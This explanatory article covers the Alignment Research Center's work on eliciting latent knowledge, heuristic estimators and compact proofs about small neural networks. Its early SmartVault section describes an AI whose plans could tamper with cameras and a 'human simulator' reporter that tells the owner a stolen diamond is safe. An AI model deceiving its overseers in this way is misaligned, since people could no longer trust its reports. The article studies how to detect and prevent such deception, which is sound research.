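# Heuristic explanations of neural networks: a standard of evidence between proof and testing

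## Background: when a model's concept may not mean what we think

A heuristic explanation is a formal account of why a neural network behaves as it does on the kind of data it was trained on. It supports quantitative predictions, as a mathematical proof does, but a later argument can overturn it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the idea because proofs about large networks seem infeasible and tests reveal little about untested inputs. ARC is a non-profit in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 to work on aligning AI systems with human interests. Even among AI safety groups, it was known for abstraction, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account.

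A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. An input, encoded as a list of numbers, passes through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of parameters and applies a simple nonlinear function. The intermediate values are called activations. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures how badly the network does on some examples (a score called the loss) and shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers it. The examples come from a probability distribution called the training distribution. Because no person writes the resulting program, we don't know in advance what a given activation represents.

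### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators and guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, so an AI system does that. Its core is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner has to judge them by the predicted footage alone. Footage of a diamond on its pedestal may mean that the diamond is there, or that someone has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera.

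More cameras would help up to a point, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues also dislike that the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

The missing information is inside the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage that follows tampering, its internal computation must somehow reflect the tampering. ARC calls this latent knowledge, where "knowledge" is shorthand for information that a network computes and uses to lower its loss. In a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gives the example of a model trained to predict the next frame of a video, which may work out where each object is and how fast it is moving because that helps the prediction. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such information rather than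 whatever would look right to a person.

The most natural approach is to attach a second output stage, a "reporter", that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People supply the correct answers for training, so they must be able to judge the examples. In these examples, a weak AI runs the vault, its actions are easy to follow, and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions truthfully will also answer hard ones truthfully.

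Two different reporters fit those examples perfectly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal account of events into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted footage and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe. As long as people judge every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so the data don't favor the translator. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and gets a lower loss than the translator. The reporters' answers differ on correctly labeled cases only when a stronger AI finds a plan that deceives the people watching, which is the case the owner wanted a reporter for.

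The *intended referent* of a concept is the thing in the world that people use it to refer to. Here it is the diamond itself, not its image on camera. When a human simulator outputs "the diamond is in the vault", the output describes a person's impression of a video, yet the simulator makes no errors on the training distribution.

In a simple enough case, one could look inside the predictor and find the part that refers to the diamond. The 2021 report describes a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by probabilistic dependencies. The owner's mental model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. One can translate by searching the points for the diamond, then checking which of the owner's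 categories contains that point. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding which parts of an unfamiliar model's internal model of the world match which human concepts. ARC worried mainly about messy mismatches, in which a person might not recognise the network's internal categories as abstractions at all. The examples that come to mind tend to be tidier, with the machine thinking in atoms and the person in solid objects.

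The distinction in the toy diamond example still appears in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the agenda. The account separates an AI that makes the world good from one that makes its user think the world is good, and treats telling them apart as a technical problem.

### Two standards of evidence

Suppose someone proposes a training scheme meant to produce the direct translator. There are two common views of what it would take to believe that it works.

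ARC chose a strict standard. Its researchers played a game in which a "builder" proposes a scheme and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the scheme would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible story of failure is enough to reject the scheme, even if the story is improbable. But in that story, the model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and there must be good reason to think that the right answer was available in its own computation.

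One round of the game shows how hard this is. A human simulator needs the finished footage, whereas a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, so the builder penalises any reporter that relies on late stages of the predictor's computation. The breaker responds with a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond for ever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the owner's future belief is fixed, but whether the diamond will be stolen is not. A reporter under pressure to answer early then does best by reporting that the diamond is safe whenever it finds either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will think so. If that shortcut ever saves computation in training, gradient descent may find it, and the reporter could then tell the owner that a stolen diamond is safe.

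No scheme in the report holds up as a worst-case solution, although some did better than others. For example, Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset might make honest translation so much faster to compute that a penalty on computing time would favour it.

The main advantage of the worst-case method is speed. Researchers can rule out many schemes on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and they can study failures that existing models are too weak to exhibit. The method also addresses the worry that safeguards which depend on people catching a model out may stop working soon after models surpass people, perhaps with little warning. The Alignment Research Center openly acknowledges that the method may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. A scheme could work on every network that anyone ever trains and still be rejected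 because of a hypothetical network that nobody would train. A scheme that survives is not guaranteed to work either, since the breakers may have failed to think of a counterexample.

Typical-case evidence, by contrast, concerns what trained models tend to do. Gradient descent may find translators as a matter of course, since the predictor has already inferred what happened and the simplest way to answer a question may be to read off the result. ARC found this plausible at first sight. Experiments can provide direct evidence about it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that simple linear readouts of the middle layers still usually recovered the correct answer. The game between builder and breaker could not have produced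 this finding, because it is a fact about actual networks.

This evidence may not extend to the SmartVault's hard cases. The experimenters planted the errors themselves and knew the truth, so they could check the readouts, but nobody can do that in the hard cases. The evidence may also not apply to future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub (2025), judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Those two opinions are consistent if good behaviour today depends on conditions that more capable models will not meet.

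So the disagreement is largely about whether future models will resemble current ones in the respects that matter. Optimists think ELK will turn out to be easy in practice, or that weaker AI systems, which we can still oversee, can help solve it before it becomes a serious problem. ARC replied that it would rather not have to rely on hope.

### What random samples can reveal

Typical-case evidence usually comes from sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the usual way to estimate a network's average output is to draw many possible inputs, run them through the model and take the mean.

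If the output has standard deviation σ, the mean of N independent samples typically misses the true average by about σ/√N. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, and reducing it to εσ takes about 1/ε² samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 on about 49% of its inputs, where a naive calculation predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples are enough to notice the difference, because the standard error is then 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, half the gap of 0.01. For a given σ, the error does not depend on the size of the circuit or the number of possible inputs, which makes sampling hard to beat.

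Testing on random samples is bad at detecting rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that N samples contain no disasters is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np). That chance is about 37% when p = 1/N, and 99% for a one-in-a-million disaster and 10,000 samples. A tester who sees no disasters in those 10,000 samples can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/N, or three in ten thousand, which is 300 times the actual rate. At that actual rate, a system that handled a hundred million requests a day would fail about a hundred times daily.

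A larger sampling budget eventually fixes this problem, but it doesn't help with the SmartVault, because the direct translator and the human simulator agree on the whole training distribution. Even unlimited samples from it would not distinguish them. Sampling measures how often a model gets the answer right on similar inputs, but the two reporters differ in why they get it right, which starts to matter when the inputs change.

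### A standard in between

A proof would cover every input, but it would have to bound the worst case for every interaction between the parts of a network, including interactions incidental to the behaviour in question. For this reason, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* considers provable guarantees unrealistic for large networks. A heuristic explanation instead assumes that parts of a computation are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and gives a best estimate based on the connections found so far. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives an estimate of 1/10, which holds until somebody finds a pattern that changes it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, stress that this differs from simulation as well as from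 proof, because it gives a reason to expect the answer, barring some overlooked structure, while a simulation only gives examples. For a neural network, the explanation would be a formal object, possibly as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, and an algorithm called a heuristic estimator would use it to calculate a number such as the probability of a catastrophic output. That number could change if someone finds structure the explanation missed, so how much to trust it depends on how thorough the search for such structure has been.

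### How the programme developed

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. ARC published the ELK report in December 2021, the year ARC was founded. It expected to be much closer by the end of 2022 to either solving the problem or understanding what made it difficult, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* later described most of the report's schemes as alternatives that ARC was no longer pursuing.

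The paper on the presumption of independence, published in November 2022, posed the formal problem of building an estimator that accepts sound heuristic arguments and rejects spurious ones. Around the same time, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC returned to the example of the diamond and the cameras and looked for a way to flag predictions that look normal for an abnormal reason. Much of the work over the next two years was on what a heuristic explanation is and how to tell a good one from a bad one.

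In 2025, ARC narrowed its goal to beating random sampling at estimating the outputs of neural networks. This gave its researchers a concrete problem where they could measure success. In 2026, they reported beating random sampling for wide networks with random parameters, without running the networks.

Christiano was away from ARC for part of this period, heading AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. Patel (2026) introduces him as the head of ARC in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November.

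## Heuristic estimators: calculated guesses that new arguments can revise

A heuristic explanation starts by assuming that the parts of a computation are unrelated. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues stated this assumption as a rule and called it the presumption of independence. Suppose we know the averages of two quantities, X and Y, and want the average of their product. If X and Y are independent, then E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E stands for the average. If they are related, the answer may be quite different, and the relationship may be very hard to work out. The rule is to estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] anyway, and to revise the estimate when someone finds a connection. For two events, the first estimate of the chance that both happen is the product of their probabilities.

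Mathematicians have long reasoned this way, and Terence Tao set out nearly the same rule in a 2012 blog post. The new step in 2022 was an attempt to turn this reasoning into an algorithm.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Most mathematicians expect that there are infinitely many, but nobody has proved it.

According to the prime number theorem, about one integer in ln n is prime near a large number n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Whether a particular number is prime isn't random, so this probability describes our ignorance before we check. If we presume that "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" are independent, the chance of both is 1/ln²n, or about one in 191 near a million. Adding up this chance for every n below a million predicts about 6,247 pairs of primes that differ by 2.

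But the two events are not independent. Any prime n above 2 is odd, so n + 2 is odd too. An odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number chosen at random, so the estimate doubles.

Divisibility by 3 lowers the factor again. Two unrelated numbers would both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But n and n + 2 both avoid it only when n leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which happens a third of the time. So we multiply by 1/3 ÷ 4/9 = 3/4, and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. The same reasoning for 5 gives 3/5 ÷ 16/25 = 15/16. Each odd prime p contributes (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², and multiplying all of these by the initial 2 gives about 1.32.

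| Argument added | Factor | Predicted pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,247 |
| If n is odd, so is n + 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Neither is a multiple of 3 | 1.5 | 9,370 |
| Neither is a multiple of 5 | 1.41 | 8,785 |
| Neither is a multiple of any larger prime | 1.32 | 8,248 |

A computer can count the pairs below a million almost instantly, and there are 8,169. The final estimate of 8,248 is about 1% too high. If twin primes were scattered at random with this density, the count would typically vary by about √8,248, or 91, so an error of 79 is unsurprising.

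Each row corrects an independence assumption in the row above. The corrections don't always improve the estimate. The first estimate was 24% too low, and the argument about odd numbers, though valid, made it 53% too high.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such an estimate can be wrong: chance and defeasibility, meaning that an argument nobody has noticed could change the estimate completely. As an example of chance, the uncorrected density predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. Pairs of *consecutive* primes, n and n + 1, illustrate defeasibility. The same calculation, which accounts for chance but not for missing arguments, predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many of them. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

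Their treatment of Fermat's last theorem gives a less obvious example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If we presume that sums of two cubes are distributed independently of cubes, we expect a solution for n = 3 with probability 1, and about three solutions with a and b up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty. But an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and careful work with this identity shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since no small solution exists, there are none, and the estimated probability drops from 1 to 0. For n = 4, the presumption gives a much better estimate, a 2.8% chance of a solution. Successive corrections change this to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%, and checking more small cases then brings it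 below 0.01%.

The 2022 paper gives a rough idea of how often a revision is as drastic as the one for cubes. The researchers sampled from 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments and had no formal test for a spurious one.

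The method also works outside number theory. Imagine 15 frictionless balls that start at random on the left half of a pool table and move in random directions. To find the chance that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds, we would have to track 60 numbers, two for each ball's position and two for its velocity. If we presume that the balls are independent, we only need the probability distribution of a single ball, which is described by four numbers. The answer is then extremely close to 50%. The calculation takes no more work for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which nobody could simulate. Here too, presuming independence leaves out a small effect. If every ball happens to move almost straight up and down the table, the balls may never collide and may all stay on the left. This is very unlikely, but after a long enough time it accounts for most of the tiny remaining bias towards the left.

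### From informal guesses to an algorithm

In these examples, a person decided which arguments to accept and how to adjust the estimate. A heuristic estimator would do this mechanically. It is an algorithm G that takes a formally defined quantity Y and an explanation π (not the number) and returns an estimate, written G(Y|π). The explanation consists of one or more formal arguments.

Heuristic estimators are modeled on proof checkers, programs that check whether a proposed proof of a statement is valid. Without a valid proof, a proof checker doesn't establish whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even when it is given no arguments (π is empty), and adding an argument can change that number. It has to accept several arguments at once because a single heuristic argument, unlike a proof, doesn't settle the question.

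Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Given no arguments, G should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and return 20 × 4.5 = 90. If G is then given a proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, for example by checking that 101 lies between 10.049875² and 10.049876², the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 90, and once G has all twenty proofs it returns the true sum, 78.

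A person or another algorithm has to find the arguments in π, and G's estimate can only be as good as those arguments. For a trained neural network, Y might be the average loss. Without arguments, G should treat the network's parameters as random and predict a high loss. An explanation of the structure that training produced should bring the estimate down towards the actual loss.

This definition includes sampling, since a program that averages a network's output on a thousand random inputs also produces an estimate. Christiano and colleagues want to exclude such programs but cannot say formally how. Suppose Y is a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, and someone computes a thousand of them and finds that each equals 7. A sampler would estimate that the other terms are about 7 too. The *deductive* estimator that ARC wants changes its estimate only for the computed terms, so if one is 1 higher than expected,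 the estimate of the total rises by 1. It would change its estimate for the remaining terms only if π contained a reason why they equal 7. A sampler that chose its inputs by a fixed, random-looking rule would be deterministic but still not deductive, because it would explain just as little as a random one.

### What a sensible estimator must satisfy

The 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have. Two are informal because they depend on what counts as "irrelevant" or "related".

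- **Constants.** If Y is just a number c, then G(c|π) = c.
- **Linearity.** For fixed numbers a and b, G(aX + bY|π) = aG(X|π) + bG(Y|π).
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone who has a proof that Y ≥ 0 can convert it into an argument. Once π contains that argument, G(Y|π) is never negative, whatever else π contains.
- **Irrelevant arguments (informal).** Adding an argument that has no bearing on Y leaves the estimate unchanged.
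- **Order and repetition.** Rearranging or repeating arguments makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence (informal).** If π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY|π) = G(X|π)G(Y|π).

The list is short, but in 2022 its authors knew of no estimator that satisfied all of it. The simplest candidates fail. One accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. A sensible estimate for the probability that both are 1 is 1/4. But the only provable bounds on AB are 0 and 1, so this estimator returns 1/2, and it does the same for each of the other three combinations. Exactly one of the four combinations must hold, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2. The estimator violates both linearity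 and the presumption of independence.

Another candidate is for Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single output. It treats the inputs to each gate as independent and works forward to the output. In one example with three inputs, it estimates a 30/64 (47%) probability that the output is 1, but the true probability is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two intermediate gates share an input. The algorithm has no way to take in heuristic arguments, so we cannot use one to correct this error.

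Cumulant propagation, which passes means, covariances and higher-order statistics through a computation step by step, comes closest to having every property on the list. It fails only to respect proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 between X and Y and also between Y and Z. The covariance between X and Z is missing, so the method takes it to be 0. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, even though a square provably cannot have a negative average.

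Replacing every such negative estimate with 0 would break linearity and discard the information gained from the calculation. In this example, a better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42. But Christiano and colleagues knew of no similar fix for missing higher-order statistics that avoids an exponential increase in computing time.

Eric Neyman, a co-author of both papers, studied an estimator for Boolean circuits in his doctoral thesis. It uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find estimates that meet all the constraints imposed by linearity and respect for proofs. According to the 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues, however, it has many drawbacks. For example, arguments containing no useful information still change its estimates.

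### Cherry-picked arguments

The list does not require that an extra argument never make an estimate worse, though one might expect it to. The twin primes example shows why this requirement would be too strong. A simpler example is the sum A + B + C, where each term is either +1 or −1 and the default estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, and a correct proof has moved the estimate further from it.

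This can happen even if the person supplying the arguments is impartial, and the problem is worse if that person wants a particular answer. Take a sum of a thousand such terms, half of them +1 and half −1, so that the true total is 0. Someone who proves the values of only 300 positive terms raises the estimate to 300. Someone else could lower it to −500 by proving only the negative terms. By choosing which valid proofs to submit, a person can produce any whole-number estimate from −500 to 500. Supplying the remaining proofs would correct the estimate, but nobody can compute all the terms for a large neural network.

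Clever arguments can distort estimates even more than selective ones. Number theorists often use the Cramér model, which treats the primes as a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x. The model needs corrections, such as the ones for twin primes. Christiano and colleagues observe that arguments could reach arbitrary conclusions if they were allowed to prove any property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property.

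The claim that there are no twin primes between 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 is false, since 1,000,037 and 1,000,039 are both prime. The uncorrected random model gives it a probability of about half a percent. Now take the statement "either there are no twin primes in that range, or the primes below a million are exactly the following list", followed by the correct list. This statement is true because the list is correct. But a random set has almost no chance of matching the whole list, so nearly all random sets that satisfy the statement do so by having no twin primes in the range. The rule therefore uses a true and provable statement to make a false claim almost certain.

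The 2024 paper leaves the problem open and considers two ways of handling it. G could be required to detect unfairly selected arguments. Or G could use the arguments without checking how they were selected, while a separate measure of quality rates the explanation as poor. *Surprise accounting*, which penalizes an explanation for each arbitrary choice it contains, is a candidate for that measure. It would not stop a bad argument from distorting G's estimate, but it would help a search for explanations avoid bad arguments.

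This is a serious gap for certifying a neural network, because rewarding a search process for low estimates of catastrophic behaviour selects for arguments that make the estimate low.

### An estimator should not foresee its own errors

Some unreasonable estimators satisfy the properties from 2022, so ARC looked for another property to rule out more of them. The 2024 paper takes its idea from Bayesian reasoning, in which a person updates probabilities as evidence arrives. If you can predict that tomorrow's evidence will raise your estimate, you should raise it today. Christiano and colleagues call the corresponding requirement for heuristic estimators the *principle of unpredictable errors*.

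Its simplest formal version is *iterated estimation*. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a smaller set contained in it. Then

G(G(Y|Π)|Π′) = G(Y|Π′).

The left-hand side is G's estimate, using only the smaller set, of what it would return if it had the larger one. In the square root example, G returns 90.5 when it has the proof about √101. Its estimate of what it would return after also receiving the proof about √102 should still be 90.5. The actual output will be 90, but the first proof doesn't imply that.

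A second version, *error orthogonality*, requires that

G((Y − G(Y|Π)) · G(X|Π₁)|Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both contained in Π. The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of some other quantity X from some of the same arguments. If G expected the two to be correlated, then adding a multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve it, and G should have done so already.

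Without the restriction on Π₁ and Π₂, the expression can be non-zero. Let X be the sixth digit of √101, leave Π and Π₁ empty, and let Π₂ contain the proof that the digit is 5. The estimates inside the expression are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X, while the outer estimate of Y is 90.5. The result is (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25. A non-zero result is correct because the outer estimate uses a proof that the inner estimate of Y did not.

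Both properties are attractive but have proved hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation trivially by returning G(Y|Π′) whenever the quantity has the form G(Y|Π). Both equations also involve G estimating its own output, so they are little help in deciding what G should return for a simple sum or product, which is what someone designing G most needs to know.

### Accuracy over a population

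To avoid the self-reference, Christiano and colleagues tried an objective version. They choose a probability distribution D over many expressions Y of the same kind and ask that the errors average out over D. Formally, an estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0,

where E is now an ordinary average over D. When X is the constant 1, this means that f is right on average. For other predictors, it means that no multiple of X would improve f.

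Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator f = 3c₂ is right on average, so it is accurate with respect to 1. But its error is 2c₁, which anyone who knows c₁ could predict, so it is not accurate with respect to c₁. Linear regression is the standard way to combine several predictors without leaving such predictable errors. ARC tried to merge arguments this way, using regression to combine the estimates each argument produced, but ran into trouble on both problems it tested.

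The first problem was to find the average product of n normally distributed, possibly correlated variables. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs. There are 3 ways for four variables and 654,729,075 for twenty, so a practical estimate includes only some of them. To merge two arguments that each supply a partial sum, using regression, we need to know how many pairings they share. Counting these is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, which has no known efficient algorithm.

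The result rules out efficient exact merging by regression, assuming that such counting problems are intractable. The authors conjecture that no other efficient method would be exact either. Approximate merging is possible by drawing random pairings from one set and checking how many belong to the other, but the running time can grow exponentially if the two sets are nearly identical.

The second problem was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute a permanent, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for all possible choices. The permanent of a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. The calculation becomes infeasible for large tables.

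Different presumptions of independence lead to different estimates. For this table, using only the row totals gives 10.5, using the column totals gives 12, and using only the grand total gives 12.5. A natural way to merge them is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the grand-total estimate, which gives 10.08. One small table can't show that this formula is good, but the formula is also justified because it corrects the grand-total estimate, the crudest of the three, once for the rows and once for the columns. It also never gives a negative estimate when the table has no negative entries.

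Regression merges the same three estimates with the accuracy that the theory requires, but because it corrects an estimate by adding terms, it can give a negative answer for a table with no negative entries. The natural formula corrects by multiplying, which avoids this problem but fails the accuracy test. Christiano and colleagues found no principled estimator that was accurate in this sense and also avoided such negative answers.

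They also pointed out a deeper weakness, that the choice of D is arbitrary. We usually want to estimate one particular quantity, with no given population of similar ones. They concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality, and that they had no satisfactory formal version of the principle.

As of October 2024, no known estimator met all the requirements. ARC has since described fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems it can write as averages of random products. This is progress on estimating particular quantities, but it does not by itself provide the general-purpose estimator G of the 2022 paper.

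### Is one formalism enough?

Researchers outside ARC who consider its questions worthwhile have objected that even if someone found such a G, it might not be the right foundation for understanding neural networks. They see heuristic estimation as essentially a generalisation of statistical independence, in which one decides which parts of a system to treat as noise and which to treat as unrelated given certain facts about them. This may be useful without being the best way to describe everything a network does. Similarly, cellular automata are interesting, but that is little reason to expect a theory of all physics to be built on them. Trained networks probably have special features, such as approximate symmetries or structure that differs from one scale to another, and a good theory may have to start from those.

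The critics would therefore like to see more real examples. An image model, for instance, must represent the random texture of a cat's fur. When the critics raised this objection in 2024, ARC had not proposed which independence assumptions would describe that texture.

The response from within ARC conceded that the most specific version of the programme was probably too specific and that ARC had concentrated on it too much, but it defended with some confidence the broad aim of explaining networks mathematically. It added that ARC's research had been moving in a less specific direction. The 2024 paper was an exception because it mostly covers work from 2023, but it too ends by proposing *activation modelling*, which would train a probability distribution to describe a network's activations instead of deriving an estimator from a list of properties.

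ARC still had a reason to prefer mathematics to explanations in words. Much interpretability research tries to describe a network's internal parts in terms people can understand, and such descriptions may not exist for the behaviours that matter most. ARC also thought that this research had rarely beaten simpler methods on practical tasks. The critics considered that test too harsh for a young science, since by the same test Darwin's theory would have had no value until somebody used it to breed better crops.

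The objection seems strongest against the original hope for a single estimator covering number theory, circuits and neural networks, since two fairly simple problems were enough to defeat the accuracy approach. It is weaker against an estimator for one type of quantity. An algorithm that predicts the average output of a certain class of networks doesn't have to handle questions about twin primes, and anyone can compare its predictions with sampling results.

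## Scoring an explanation against a proof

Since cherry-picked arguments can mislead an estimator, we need a separate way to measure how good an explanation is. For proofs, one measure is how much computation the explanation saves. Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands how it works should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured this saving on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. ARC funded the project and, when the results came out, published the details of surprise accounting, which applies to explanations that fall short of proof.

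### What a proof about a network contains

The theorems in the 2024 study all have the form

average score ≥ b,

where the average is over the input distribution, and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. So b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads the network's parameters and calculates b. The other is a mathematical argument that the program never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever parameters it reads. This argument is short compared with the list of parameters, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes. The time people spend studying the network before they write the program doesn't count, as Gross explained to Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*.

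Two proofs about a network's accuracy are always available. One is that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation but is uninformative. The other is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Running a perfect network on half of the inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 50%, so even without any understanding of the network, the guarantee grows in proportion to the computation. Gross and colleagues wanted to know how much understanding the network could improve on this.

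Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, which differed only in their random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single layer with one attention head, a component that sets how much each input item contributes to the output. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on every network.

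There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and checking them all takes a minute or so. But each additional number in the list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. A list of 20 numbers has about 10³⁶ possible inputs, too many for any computer to check. A language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words and word fragments, and its inputs can be thousands of items long.

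### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

To shorten the proofs, the researchers first reverse-engineered the trained networks, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, almost regardless of their order in the list, and then copies whatever gets most of the weight.

The head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers, so if no single smaller number can make the network answer wrongly, no mixture of smaller numbers can either. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number in the list and one other. The number of such triples doesn't grow with the length of the list. This proof took about 34 million arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 140 trillion for checking every input, and guaranteed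 an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

Even shorter proofs can't look at all three values together. They add up the worst effect of each part of the network, although these worst cases may never occur on the same input. The best of these proofs took about 2 million operations and guaranteed only 70.2%. When one part's effect depends strongly on the largest number and only weakly on a third number, this proof uses algebra to move most of the effect into a calculation that already tracks the largest number. Without this step, the same amount of computation guaranteed only 34.9%. Some other short proofs guaranteed practically nothing.

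Understanding seems to matter separately from proof length. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention more closely matched the simplified description. The evidence is modest, since even for the strategy with the clearest trend, the closeness of this match accounted for only 41% of the variation in the guarantee. The researchers also acknowledged that their proofs had taught them nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

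### Why small errors compound

The attention calculation involves a product of four matrices. In this product, one simple pattern, "attend more to larger numbers", is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest of the product looks almost random and has little effect on the answers.

A proof still has to show that the remainder is harmless. Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 independent errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The total is typically about 100, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 10,000. Gross and colleagues met this problem when they simplified each of the four matrices separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

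In this network, multiplying out the matrices solves the problem with a manageable amount of computation. Larger networks have nonlinear functions between the matrices, and a proof has to cover the many ways those functions could behave.

The Alignment Research Center has doubts about proofs for large networks because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. Gross was less pessimistic, and told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle. He suggested that further training could suppress noise that serves no purpose. Where the noise comes from other useful parts of the network, one could rearrange the network so that its design prevents the parts from interfering, rather than relying on luck. He also suggested proving what one can about the structured parts and using sampling or default assumptions for the rest. This was roughly how he saw heuristic arguments, though he noted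 that ARC did not see them this way.

### What followed

Later studies of small networks produced better explanations, and the proofs helped to show which networks the researchers had understood. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs to check. The networks had learned a symmetric procedure, and a perfectly symmetric version of a network needs only one test input. The proof then has to bound how far the real network differs from this version. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half.

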